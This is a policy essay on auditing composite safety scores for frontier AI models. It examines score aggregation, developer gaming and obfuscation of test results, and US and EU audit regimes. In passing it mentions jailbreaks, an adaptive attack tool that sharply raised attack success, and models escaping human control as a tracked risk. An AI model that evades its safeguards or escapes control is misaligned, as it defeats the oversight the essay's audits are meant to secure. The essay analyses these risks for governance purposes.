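# Can Regulators Audit Composite Safety Scores for Frontier AI Models Without Encouraging Obfuscation?

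## What would be scored, who would audit it, and what would count as obfuscation?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable of its time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer medical questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside checks on AI companies, counts a model as frontier if it is no more than one year behind the best across a broad set of capability tests. Because the best models keep improving, a model can drop out of the category without changing. Developers are the companies that build frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

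A composite score is a single number or grade calculated from several separate measurements, called components. A safety score for a frontier model might combine the share of dangerous requests it refuses, how well it resists attempts to trick it, and how often it invents facts. Composite scores are appealing because ministers, buyers and insurers can all read a single grade, while few of them will read two hundred pages of test results.

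Scores for models differ from scores for companies, though the same headline may cover both. A model's score comes from tests and holds for the version tested. Scoring a company means examining its conduct, including how well it guards its models against theft, who can stop a release, and what happens after an accident. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a company score, in which seven outside experts give letter grades across 37 indicators of responsible conduct. A good score of one kind does not imply a good score of the other. For example, thieves might steal a model that refused every dangerous request in testing and train the refusals out of it. Brundage and colleagues point out that harm can arise even from a model that its developer never releases, and they call it an "abstraction error" to judge a whole organisation from one part examined in isolation.

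Auditing a composite safety score involves four parties. The developer builds the model and holds most of the evidence about it. The scorer picks the components, decides how much each one counts and publishes the result. The auditor independently checks a claim against evidence, some of it not public. The regulator is the public authority that can demand the evidence and punish a developer for withholding or falsifying it. One body can fill two of these roles. A regulator might calculate the score itself, or a developer might score its own model and pay an auditor to vouch for the result, much as companies do with their annual accounts.

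### What an auditor can establish

The public has long taken a financial audit as a guarantee, for example that there is no fraud, when the auditor's mandate is much narrower. Brundage and colleagues call this an expectations gap. The same gap could easily arise with a safety score, because "audited" might refer to any of three claims.

The narrowest claim to audit is that the scorer calculated the score correctly. An auditor applies the stated formula to the components and checks whether the result matches the score. This takes little work and requires no access to the model.

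A more demanding claim is that the components are true, meaning that the developer ran the reported test on the released model and got the reported result. To check this, an auditor needs test logs, the model itself and usually conversations with staff. How far anyone should trust the auditor's finding depends on how much the auditor had to take on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to express this, ranging from audits that rely heavily on information from the company to audits that can rule out significant deception. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible, so for now even a diligent auditor can confirm the components only in part.

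Most readers of a score care about a further claim, that its components measure safety. An accurately reported refusal rate may still reveal little about what a patient attacker could extract. Verifying this claim requires research on the tests themselves and evidence of what happens once people use the model; company records are not enough. An auditor who may only confirm the developer's chosen measurements cannot investigate it, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to set their own metrics and criteria.

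### Lying, gaming and obfuscating

A rule requires a hypothetical developer, Larkfield, to show that any model it offers to the public refuses at least 900 of 1,000 dangerous requests, which the regulator has published. Half of the requests are made in ordinary chat and half while the model is using software tools to work through a task. Larkfield's model refuses 465 of the 500 in chat but only 375 of the 500 with tools, so it fails with a total of 840.

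Larkfield could lie. It reports 930, and the figure is false. Anyone who reruns the test on the same model will find out.

Larkfield could also game the test, which means raising a measurement without improving what it stands for. It could train the model on the published requests until the model refuses 930 of them, then truthfully report 930. Given 1,000 new requests of the same kind, the model would still refuse about 840.

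Larkfield could instead obfuscate by taking the tools out of the public model and selling them in a separate product, by private contract, to business customers. The public model then gets all 1,000 requests in chat, refuses 93% of them, and passes. Larkfield has stated nothing false and has not trained on the test, and a fresh set of requests would give the same result. But the dangerous part of the system is now in a product the rule doesn't cover, and Larkfield no longer has to report the weak result, 375 out of 500.

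"Compliance by obfuscation", which is not an established term, here means meeting the letter of a requirement in a way that makes the real risk harder to see. The definition depends on effect rather than motive because outsiders can seldom prove motive. Larkfield, for example, may have had sound commercial reasons for splitting its product. Withholding information counts as obfuscation only when it also hides the risk from the people responsible for checking it. Developers already withhold details of how their models might help someone build a chemical or biological weapon, because publishing them could help an attacker, but an auditor bound to secrecy can still read them.

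An auditor who only recalculates the score will miss the lie, the gaming and the obfuscation. Rerunning the test will catch the lie, and testing with new questions will catch the gaming. To catch the obfuscation, an auditor has to ask what else Larkfield runs and sells, and needs some way to know that the answer is complete. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem and regard it as the central difficulty of verification at the higher assurance levels.

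A company can also obfuscate simply by giving auditors too many documents. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. He thinks an auditor with a million documents is no better off than one with none, and that auditors first need access to people.

### Goodhart's law and creative compliance

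Goodhart's law is a well-known explanation of gaming. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the sentence in full. The popular version of the law is that a measure that becomes a target tends to stop being a good measure. For example, refusal rates may track safety fairly well while nothing depends on them. Once a licence depends on them, developers will work on refusal rates, which may then no longer track safety as well.

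Manheim and Garrabrant describe a family of failures in which people use a metric to improve a system until further improvement on the metric does no good or does harm. This can happen even to a sincere safety team, so Goodhart's law covers more than gaming. But the law doesn't cover whether an outsider can still see the risk, which is what matters most in obfuscation.

The nearest established idea to obfuscation is creative compliance, which Doreen McBarnet developed through research on tax and company accounts. *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (McBarnet, 2001) distinguishes it from willing compliance, grudging compliance and plain non-compliance. Creative compliers satisfy the wording of a law while defeating its purpose, and they can defend what they do as perfectly legal.

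Her best example is the "orphan subsidiary", which British companies used widely in the 1980s. A parent company had to include its subsidiaries' debts and losses in its own accounts. Under the Companies Act 1985, company B was a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity or controlled the composition of B's board. To avoid meeting either test, A would take half the shares and its bank would take the other half in a different class, and each would appoint half of the directors. But A's directors had two votes each and the bank's had one. A therefore controlled B in practice, and could run its riskiest ventures through B while keeping the resulting debts out of the group's accounts.

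Larkfield's separate product works the same way, with software instead of shares. Not all creative compliance hides something, though. When the British government extended national insurance, a payroll charge, to bonuses paid in commodities traded on a recognised exchange, some financial firms switched to paying bonuses in fine wine. That cost the Treasury money but did not mislead anyone about a firm's financial health. The orphan subsidiary did. *After Enron Will "Whiter Than White Collar Crime" Still Wash?* (McBarnet, 2006) examines other misleading practices after the collapse of Enron, an American energy company that had used legal repackaging to look financially strong. Compliance by obfuscation is close to this concealing kind of creative compliance, but an AI developer can use engineering choices as well as legal ones.

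McBarnet draws two lessons that apply directly here. Precise rules help people who want to avoid them, because the definitions and thresholds show how to do it. And regulators can't impose penalties until they have contested the claim of compliance, which is slower and less certain than punishing a lie. British accounting regulators responded by requiring companies to report the substance of a transaction, whatever its legal form.

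### Two kinds of decoupling

Creative compliance is deliberate, but reports can also drift from reality less conspicuously, through what sociologists call decoupling. In *Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) observe that schools, hospitals and many other organisations survive by having the departments, credentials and procedures the public expects. These do not always help with the work, and close inspection would document the mismatch. So the organisation keeps its formal structure separate from its daily work, and inspection becomes a ceremony. Meyer and Rowan write that "hospitals treat, not cure, patients", and that hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates. Outsiders mostly accept the arrangement in good faith.

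Meyer and Rowan thought this was most likely where output is hard to judge. They noted that customers and governments can inspect a car and a court can condemn it, but a high-school graduate is harder to discredit. For now, judging a frontier model's safety is more like judging the graduate than the car.

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguished two kinds of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation does not do what its policy promises, as when Larkfield undertakes to test every model before release but skips the test in a busy month. In means–ends decoupling, the organisation does everything it promised but does not achieve the intended result, as when Larkfield tests every model with tests that cannot detect the dangerous ability. Bromley and Powell considered means–ends decoupling more widespread and more consequential,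 and they expected it to make organisations more complicated, lead to endless reform and divert resources from the main goal.

Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, object to using the word "decoupling" both for failing to carry out a policy and for carrying out a policy that does not work. They argue that the first is a matter of keeping up appearances and the second is a technical failure. Whether or not this is good sociology, the distinction is useful to a regulator. Penalties are appropriate for a developer that skipped its tests, but fining a developer that ran bad tests because the rule prescribed them would punish it for the regulator's mistake. The remedy in that case is better tests. Haack and Schoeneborn add that gaps between policy and practice can close with time, because companies find it harder to back out of public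 commitments.

Closing one gap may even widen the other. Wijen (2014), in *Means Versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, considers voluntary sustainability standards, such as labels for timber, fish and coffee, in fields where outsiders struggle to observe practices, trace causes or measure results. To stop companies from adopting a standard in name only, its designers write concrete, uniform rules and attach strong incentives to them. Such rules fit varied and complicated situations badly and discourage companies from using their own judgement about the goal, so the standard may achieve less even as compliance rises. Wijen's argument is theoretical, and some of the studies he reviews find that such standards help, while others find that they do little or nothing. He also thinks that designers can soften the trade-off, for instance by getting companies to adopt the goal as their own.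 But AI safety is just as opaque as the fields he describes, and an auditor who holds developers strictly to the components of a score is applying the remedy he worries about.

### Why the question is live

Lawmakers have begun to require outside checks on frontier developers by law, and developers have begun to promise them. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of internal risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but could not redact findings just because they were unfavourable. Krywko reports that there is still no standard for a rigorous audit. Lilian Edwards, a law professor at Newcastle, expects the redactions to be decided on political and commercial grounds.

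The published scores depend largely on what companies choose to disclose. The grades in the Future of Life Institute's index draw mostly on public policies, research, news reporting and company disclosures, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Five of the nine companies also completed the institute's survey; Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) makes clear that the results are averaged expert judgements, not the product of an independent audit. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers of frontier models rarely report results on responsible-AI tests, and that transparency about such models fell in 2025 after improving the year before. Brundage and colleagues add that public documents seldom give a test's exact conditions, or enough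 detail for a reader to tell whether the developer softened or withheld bad results.

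## How is a composite score calculated, and what can it hide?

To build a composite score, a scorer chooses what to measure, puts the measurements on a common scale, decides how much weight to give each one, combines them, and usually converts the result to a grade. Changing any of these steps can move a developer up or down a ranking even if its models stay the same, so an auditor has to examine all five to understand what a grade means.

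### From measurements to weights

A score does not show readers what the scorer left out. AILuminate, a safety test for chatbots, comes from MLCommons, a non-profit association of companies and academics that develops standard tests for AI. It covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and unqualified medical or legal advice. As Ghosh, Luger and colleagues explain in *AILUMINATE* (2025), it does not cover bias, long conversations or expert attackers. The lack of expert attackers is a big gap. In a preliminary study that the paper describes, a tool that adapts its prompts to the model under attack raised the prompts' effectiveness from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds.

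Companies also dispute the choice of components. The French developer Mistral came last in the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index, and according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, it replied that the framework does not suit its approach. Mistral releases models that anyone can download and modify, which makes it very hard to stop customers from training away the safeguards. The complaint therefore seems fair for some indicators, such as whether a company prevents this, but it is less clear why Mistral could not publish a whistleblowing policy.

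Measurements rarely come in the same unit. One may be the percentage of requests refused and another the hours an expert needed to break the safeguards. A common way to convert them is to give the worst model in the group 0 and the best 100, and to place the rest in proportion. If three models refuse 97%, 98% and 99% of dangerous requests, they score 0, 50 and 100, so a gap of two percentage points fills the whole scale. If a fourth model that refuses only 60% joins the group, the original three score about 95, 97 and 100, though none of them has changed. An auditor therefore can't recalculate such a score without knowing which other models the scorer included.

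Giving every part of a score equal weight is itself a choice, though scorers often do it to avoid choosing weights. The Future of Life Institute weights its six domains equally, but Information Sharing has ten indicators and Existential Safety, which covers preparation for extreme risks, has four. If reviewers weighted the indicators within each domain equally, each Existential Safety indicator would make up 1/24 of the total score and each Information Sharing indicator 1/60.

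### Three ways to combine the same numbers

Suppose that a score has n equally weighted components, x₁ to xₙ, each on a scale from 0 to 100. There are three simple ways to combine them:

- Arithmetic mean: (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n
- Geometric mean: (x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ)^(1/n), which is the nth root of the product
- Minimum: the smallest of x₁, x₂, …, xₙ

Model A scores 70 on all five components of a composite safety score. Model B scores 95 on four of them and 10 on the fifth, which might measure how well it resists helping with biological weapons.

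| Rule | Model A | Model B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 70 | 78 | B |
| Geometric mean | 70 | 60.6 | A |
| Minimum | 70 | 10 | A |

B ranks first under the arithmetic mean because its four high scores make up for the low one. This is called compensation, and an arithmetic mean allows it without limit. Even if B scored zero on biological weapons, its mean would be 76 (380 divided by 5), which is still higher than A's.

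The geometric mean penalizes a weak component more than the arithmetic mean does, because it responds to proportional changes. Raising B's weak component from 10 to 11 adds about 1.2 points to its geometric mean, while raising one of the 95s to 96 adds about 0.13. Either change adds 0.2 to the arithmetic mean. A developer that wants a higher geometric mean therefore has good reason to improve its worst component first. But strong components still partly compensate for a weak one. B would match A's score once its fifth component reached about 21, which few people would call acceptable for biological weapons. A single zero also makes the whole geometric mean zero, however high the other components are.

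Using the lowest component result as the composite score prevents high results from offsetting low ones, but it discards most of the evidence. A model with 10 on every component would get the same score as B. One badly built test can also determine the composite score.

The weights can matter as much as the rule for combining the scores. A weighted arithmetic mean is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where the weights add up to 1. If the fifth component has weight w and the other four share the rest, B scores 95 − 85w, while A scores 70 whatever the weights. B leads when w is 20%, as in the example, but A leads once w passes about 29%. Two sensible people could easily differ by that much on how much weight to give biological weapons.

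The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends that scorers test for this kind of fragility by recalculating the results with different components, conversions, weights and combining rules, and report how far the rankings move. An auditor can run the same test if the scorer hands over the component scores.

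### Floors

A component floor is a minimum score that a model must reach on one component, whatever it scores on the others. With a floor of 50 on each component, Model A passes and Model B fails. Models that pass can then be ranked by their mean scores. Defra's *Scoring & Implementation*, the British environment department's guidance on rating how prepared organisations are for AI, has a strict version of this rule. To reach a level, an organisation must meet every criterion at that level and every level below it.

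Larkfield's rule required a total of 900 refusals out of 1,000 requests across chat and tool use, with no separate minimum for either. A model could therefore pass by refusing all 500 chat requests while complying with 100 of the 500 tool-use requests. Requiring at least 450 refusals in each category would have prevented that, though Larkfield could still have moved the tools to another product.

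Floors have drawbacks too. The regulator has to justify each one, and a developer that has just cleared a floor has little reason to improve that component further. Chance also matters a great deal near the floor. If the floor is 90%, a model that refuses 90% of dangerous requests in the long run will still fail almost half of the time, by refusing fewer than 450 of a fresh sample of 500. If it is equally close to the floor on five separate components, it will fail at least one of them about 19 times in 20. A regulator that uses floors needs large samples or a stated margin of error, or it will penalize developers for chance results.

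### An index that outsiders cannot recompute

For its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute gave its seven reviewers sheets of evidence on each company. Reviewers graded only the domains that matched their expertise, and they decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. It uses the American grade-point scale, on which an A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0, with plus and minus grades in between.

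An auditor could read the evidence the institute publishes but could not reproduce the scores from it, because the individual grades are confidential and each reviewer applied their own unstated weights. The results table gives a letter for each domain but not the underlying number, and averaging the letters does not recover the ranking. For example, the Chinese developer Z.ai has an overall score of 0.88, just ahead of Alibaba Cloud's 0.87, but converting their domain letters back into points and averaging them gives Z.ai 0.57 and Alibaba 0.68. The letters are too coarse to preserve the order, since an F can stand for any score below 0.7.

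Converting the scores to letter grades has a large effect. The published Summer 2026 grades are consistent with rounding down, where a company gets a letter only if its score reaches that letter's full value. So are the grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025). The table below compares the Summer 2026 grades with what rounding to the nearest letter would give, and includes each company's worst domain grade.

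| Company | Score | Published grade | Nearest grade | Worst domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

Rounding to the nearest letter would raise the grades of six of the nine companies. It would also change one of the institute's main findings, that three companies fail, one each from the United States, China and Europe, because only one would still fail. Neither rule is wrong, but a reader who sees only the letters would get a different impression of the industry under each rule.

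OpenAI's grade fell from C+ in the previous edition to C, missing a C+ by 0.02. If four reviewers graded a domain, one of them could have closed that gap by giving OpenAI a B- instead of a C. This edition also had a new reviewer and two new indicators, on serious incidents and military use. The lower grade is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI's conduct got worse, although the reviewers did criticise several companies, including OpenAI, for weakening their safety commitments.

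The last column shows how much high grades in some domains can offset low grades in others when they are averaged. Anthropic's overall C+ includes a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for existential safety. If the overall grade were the worst domain grade, six companies would get an F and none would get higher than a D+.

Changing the weights would have less effect at the top of the table than lower down. Anthropic's letter grade is at least as good as OpenAI's in every domain, and OpenAI's is at least as good as Google DeepMind's, so only very lopsided weights could change that order. Lower in the table, judging by the letter grades, xAI would overtake Z.ai and Alibaba if the institute dropped the domain on current harms, though an outsider can't be sure without the numerical scores.

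The institute also acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful, and that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice. The index blurs this distinction by counting a response to the institute's survey as one of its 37 indicators. xAI answered the survey for the previous edition but not for this one, and it dropped from fourth place to seventh. The published results do not show how much of that drop came from not responding. Another indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. A company can lose marks for disagreeing with that policy even if it is careful.

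### What published weights can and can't fix

Scorers can publish their weights so that anyone can check the combined score. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), a score sheet on how five companies look for risks, gives a percentage weight for each criterion. Anthropic scored 50% for covering the risks known from research and 10% for justifying the ones it left out. Each criterion counts for half, so the combined score is 30%.

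The same sheet has an example of compensation. Meta had the highest overall score for risk identification, 33%, despite scoring 13% on known risks and zero on searching for unknown ones. Those two parts carry 60% of the weight, so Meta must have scored about 70% on the rest. A reader who saw only the total would conclude that Meta was the best of the five at identifying risks, and would not see how poorly it did on those two parts.

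SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, developed the indicators that the institute uses for safety frameworks, the documents in which companies set out how they will identify and handle serious risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates the frameworks of twelve developers and explains each of its 780 scores, one for each company on each criterion. An auditor could redo the arithmetic, read the same documents and challenge any score that looked wrong. Two careful auditors might still disagree about whether a vague plan deserves 10% or 25%, but they could identify the source of their disagreement.

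That makes it far easier to audit than the institute's index, although it rates only written commitments. SaferAI itself finds many of them too vague to show whether a company has kept them. It also calculates that a company that adopted the best practice among its peers on every point would score 54%, three times the current median. The companies evidently have different strengths, which a ranking by total score hides.

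### Grading against other models

AILuminate's calculation is simpler. A group of AI models trained as evaluators reads the chatbot's responses and flags those that violate the test's standard. The score S is the percentage flagged. MLCommons then divides S by the score of a reference system to get a ratio, S*, and Ghosh and colleagues give the following bands:

| Grade | Condition |
|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1% of responses violate the standard |
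| Very Good | S* is 0.5 or less |
| Good | S* is between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Fair | S* is at least 1.5 but below 3 |
| Poor | S* is 3 or more |

MLCommons bases the reference on the two best-scoring "accessible" systems, which are fairly open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It uses the worse of the two scores, so at least two small open models are guaranteed a grade of Good or better. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* says that Good means a system is competitive with the present state of the art, not that it is free of risk.

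A grade of this kind can change while the chatbot stays the same. If 2% of a chatbot's responses violate the standard, it is graded Good when the reference's violation rate is 1.5%, but Poor when that rate is 0.6%. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time, which would make Good harder to earn. A regulator may want that, but a licence that required "at least Good" would let whoever makes the best small open models determine how many violations it allows.

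The overall grade also pools the responses from all 12 hazards, so good results on some hazards can offset bad results on another. Suppose each hazard has 1,000 prompts and the reference system violates the standard on 1% of the prompts for each. A chatbot gives 2 bad responses on each of eleven hazards and 80 on suicide and self-harm. Its overall rate is 102 out of 12,000, or 0.85%, which earns a Good. Its rate on suicide and self-harm is eight times the reference system's, which is Poor. AILuminate also grades each hazard separately, so a reader who checks those grades will find the problem. A rule that limited the overall grade to one step above the worst hazard grade would lower this chatbot's overall grade to Fair.

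The evaluators also wrongly flag many harmless responses, because their designers wanted them to miss as few bad ones as possible. The reference system's score contains the same bias, so some of the error cancels out in the ratio, but the margin of error around a result can still span more than one grade.

An auditor who had the number of flagged responses could easily calculate the grade. Reproducing that number is much harder because MLCommons keeps the official prompts and its method of combining the evaluators' verdicts secret, so that developers can't tune a model to a perfect score. MLCommons requires more transparency from others who combine results. Its *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* let users merge several official results into their own composite, but anyone who publishes one must cite every result and describe the method, and may not call the composite an official AILuminate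 score.

### Adding capability to the score

In AILuminate's first published results, for models from 2024, Google's small Gemma 2 9b received the same grade, Very Good, as Anthropic's far more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AILuminate counts bad responses but doesn't measure how useful they would be to a criminal, and a bad response from a more capable model can do more damage.

Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, combines capability and safety scores into a Risk Index. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks models from 15 developers for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of human control. For each risk, the capability score is based on tests of what a model can do, and the safety score is based on tests such as whether it refuses harmful requests. The index is higher for more capable models and lower for safer ones.

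In its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, Concordia found that the highest Risk Index on record had risen over the previous year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. A regulator can't tell from those figures alone whether models had become more capable or less safe, and the two call for different responses. The separate capability and safety scores show that models that reason through a problem before answering were much more capable than other models, but about as safe.

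Compensation is a problem here too, because good safeguards can offset dangerous abilities. The GPT and Claude models had consistently low Risk Indices. They were also the only families that always scored above 80 out of 100 on a test of 31 "jailbreaks", which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. If a very capable model has a low index mainly because its safeguards did well, anyone who finds a new jailbreak can still use its full capabilities.

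Concordia also compares models without merging the two scores. A model is on its Risk Pareto Frontier if no other model is both more capable and less safe. This comparison doesn't require deciding how much safety makes up for a given amount of capability. An auditor could rerun the tests that are public, but would need Concordia's averaging method to reproduce the capability and safety scores. Reproducing the index would also require its method of combining those two scores.

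## What can regulators demand and test today?

As of December 2026, no regulator in the European Union or the United States appears to use a composite safety score for frontier models. The Illinois statute contains no score, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the frontier AI laws of Illinois, California and New York, mentions none in the other two. The main thresholds in those laws determine who has to comply and do not measure safety. A model counts as frontier if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and the heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

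To check a composite score, a regulator would therefore have to use powers that lawmakers wrote for other purposes, and those powers vary a lot.

| Regime | Status | Who checks | What they can demand | Standard | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | The European Commission's AI Office | Documents, and access to the model | The Act, with a voluntary Code of Practice | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
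| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | State officials; no compulsory audit | Published framework, model reports, incident reports | The statute and the developer's own framework | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | A new state office; no compulsory audit | Much the same as California | The statute and the developer's own framework | $1 million, then $3 million |
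| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | An auditor hired by the developer | Necessary materials for the auditor, a redacted report for the state | The statute and the developer's own framework | $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House Accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | An auditor hired by the company | Nothing by law | The company's own controls | None |

### The European Union can test models itself

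The European Commission, the EU's executive, has the strongest powers in the table. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) lists three that the Commission can now use through its AI Office: demanding documents from a developer (Article 91 of the AI Act), running its own evaluations of a model (Article 92) and requesting corrective measures (Article 93).

The most important provision for auditing a score is Article 92 of the EU AI Act. As adopted in 2024, it lets the Commission request access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to test it. The Commission can do this when documents have not settled whether a developer complies, or to investigate a serious risk at EU level. The AI Office could therefore rerun a developer's refusal test with the same questions or new ones. Under Article 101, the Commission could fine a developer for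 refusing access, supplying misleading information or breaking the underlying rules.

The Act does not set a test that a model must pass. Developers can demonstrate compliance by following the Code of Practice, which specifies the stages of development at which they must disclose information. It also requires them to give reasons for some decisions, such as how much risk to accept. Martino Lena objects that developers still decide what is relevant and how much to explain, so a developer can meet the requirements "while disclosing little".

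Developers that sign the Code also agree to have qualified, independent evaluators test their most powerful models, in addition to their own testing. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception could apply often while few people are qualified.

Even with full access, a regulator needs to know what choices went into a test result. Martino Lena gives an example from OpenAI's published safety document for its GPT-6 Astra model. In tests of what Astra could do, OpenAI counted refusals as successes, assuming that a model that refuses a dangerous task could have done it. Suppose a model completes 30 out of 100 dangerous tasks, fails 20 and refuses 50. It scores 80% under OpenAI's rule, but 30% if refusals count as failures. OpenAI made the cautious choice and disclosed it, at least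 in part. But nothing obliged it to present the rule as a choice, and a composite score that mixed results from developers with different rules would be misleading.

She proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points at which such choices arise and make developers state what they chose at each one. The list would not tell them what to choose, and some would no doubt give empty justifications, but the AI Office could at least compare the answers. Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers.

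### California and New York collect documents

California's *SB 53* requires large developers to write, follow and publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks (a "frontier AI framework"). They must also publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

All three states define "catastrophic" narrowly. The term covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, where a model has given expert help with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaped control. Much of what goes into a safety score therefore falls outside these laws. For example, AILuminate grades how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide, which is an important risk but not a catastrophic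 one under this definition.

Ziosi (2026) explains the reasoning behind SB 53 in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer. Because companies have much of the relevant expertise, the law leaves them to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims. So far California has done more on the companies' role than on public verification. Developers must describe in their frameworks how they use outside assessors, but Latham & Watkins points out that this is the developer's own policy commitment, not a duty to be audited.

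Two more California laws, both from 2026, prepare for verification. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups on standards for independent verification organisations, which would check developers' claims. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone unregistered from offering or conducting AI audits. The coalition campaigns for such laws and testified on both bills. California does not yet require any frontier developer to hire an auditor.

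New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but in most cases gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical incident. The Paypers (2026), a trade news site, reports that a new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust will implement the Act. A research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in funding, will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the office review developers' frameworks. This could bring New York closer than the other states to testing models itself, but the article mentions no power to make a developer hand over a model. Large developers must also register by 1 January 2027, and a state spokesperson declined to explain how the state would punish those that don't.

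### What an Illinois auditor can see

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the first American law to require outside audits of frontier developers. The governor signed it in July 2026. From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result.

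The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the Act. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. The Act gives the auditor no explicit right to test the model. An auditor could probably read the logs of a refusal test, but might be unable to rerun the test.

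The state sees less than the auditor does. The developer receives the audit report, redacts what it considers necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, then publishes the rest and sends it to the state. It must describe and justify its redactions as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. But DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds no explicit right for any state body to read the full report. The Act exempts any full reports that officials hold from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps through lawsuits.

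The Act guards well against one kind of obfuscation. Larkfield could not escape the Act by moving its software tools into a separate, privately sold product, because the Act counts a model as deployed whenever its developer makes it available to a third party for use. Frameworks must also cover the risks of models that developers use only internally.

### How a weak framework passes

The Illinois audit tests compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which deals mainly with frameworks. Section 10 requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each of ten topics, including defining thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reviewing safeguards before releasing a model, and using outside assessors. The Act does not set the thresholds or specify how good the safeguards must be. It requires the developer to comply with its own framework, so the auditor largely applies a standard that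 the developer wrote.

Suppose Larkfield is choosing between two frameworks. In the first, it promises that outside experts will spend 200 hours trying to get each new model to help with biological weapons, and that it won't release the model if they succeed. In the second, it promises only that senior staff will consider the risk before each release, using methods they judge suitable, and apply proportionate safeguards.

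Larkfield then releases a model after 150 hours of expert testing, which found nothing. Under the first framework, it has broken its promise. If the auditor considers the shortfall material, the report must describe it, and the Attorney General could seek a fine of up to $1 million. Under the second framework, the auditor may need little more than a record that senior staff met and discussed the risk, so Larkfield might pass even without any expert testing. For the same model and testing, only the stronger promise exposes Larkfield to a penalty.

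Some provisions discourage weak frameworks. The Act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk, so the Attorney General could argue that a statement of good intentions does not qualify. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which makes it awkward to drop a promise. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible have real authority, and a frank auditor could use that part of the report to criticise a weak framework. But none of these provisions sets a minimum for what a framework must promise, and courts have yet to decide how little is enough. SaferAI already considers many developers' frameworks too vague to check, and the Illinois audit gives developers a reason to keep them vague.

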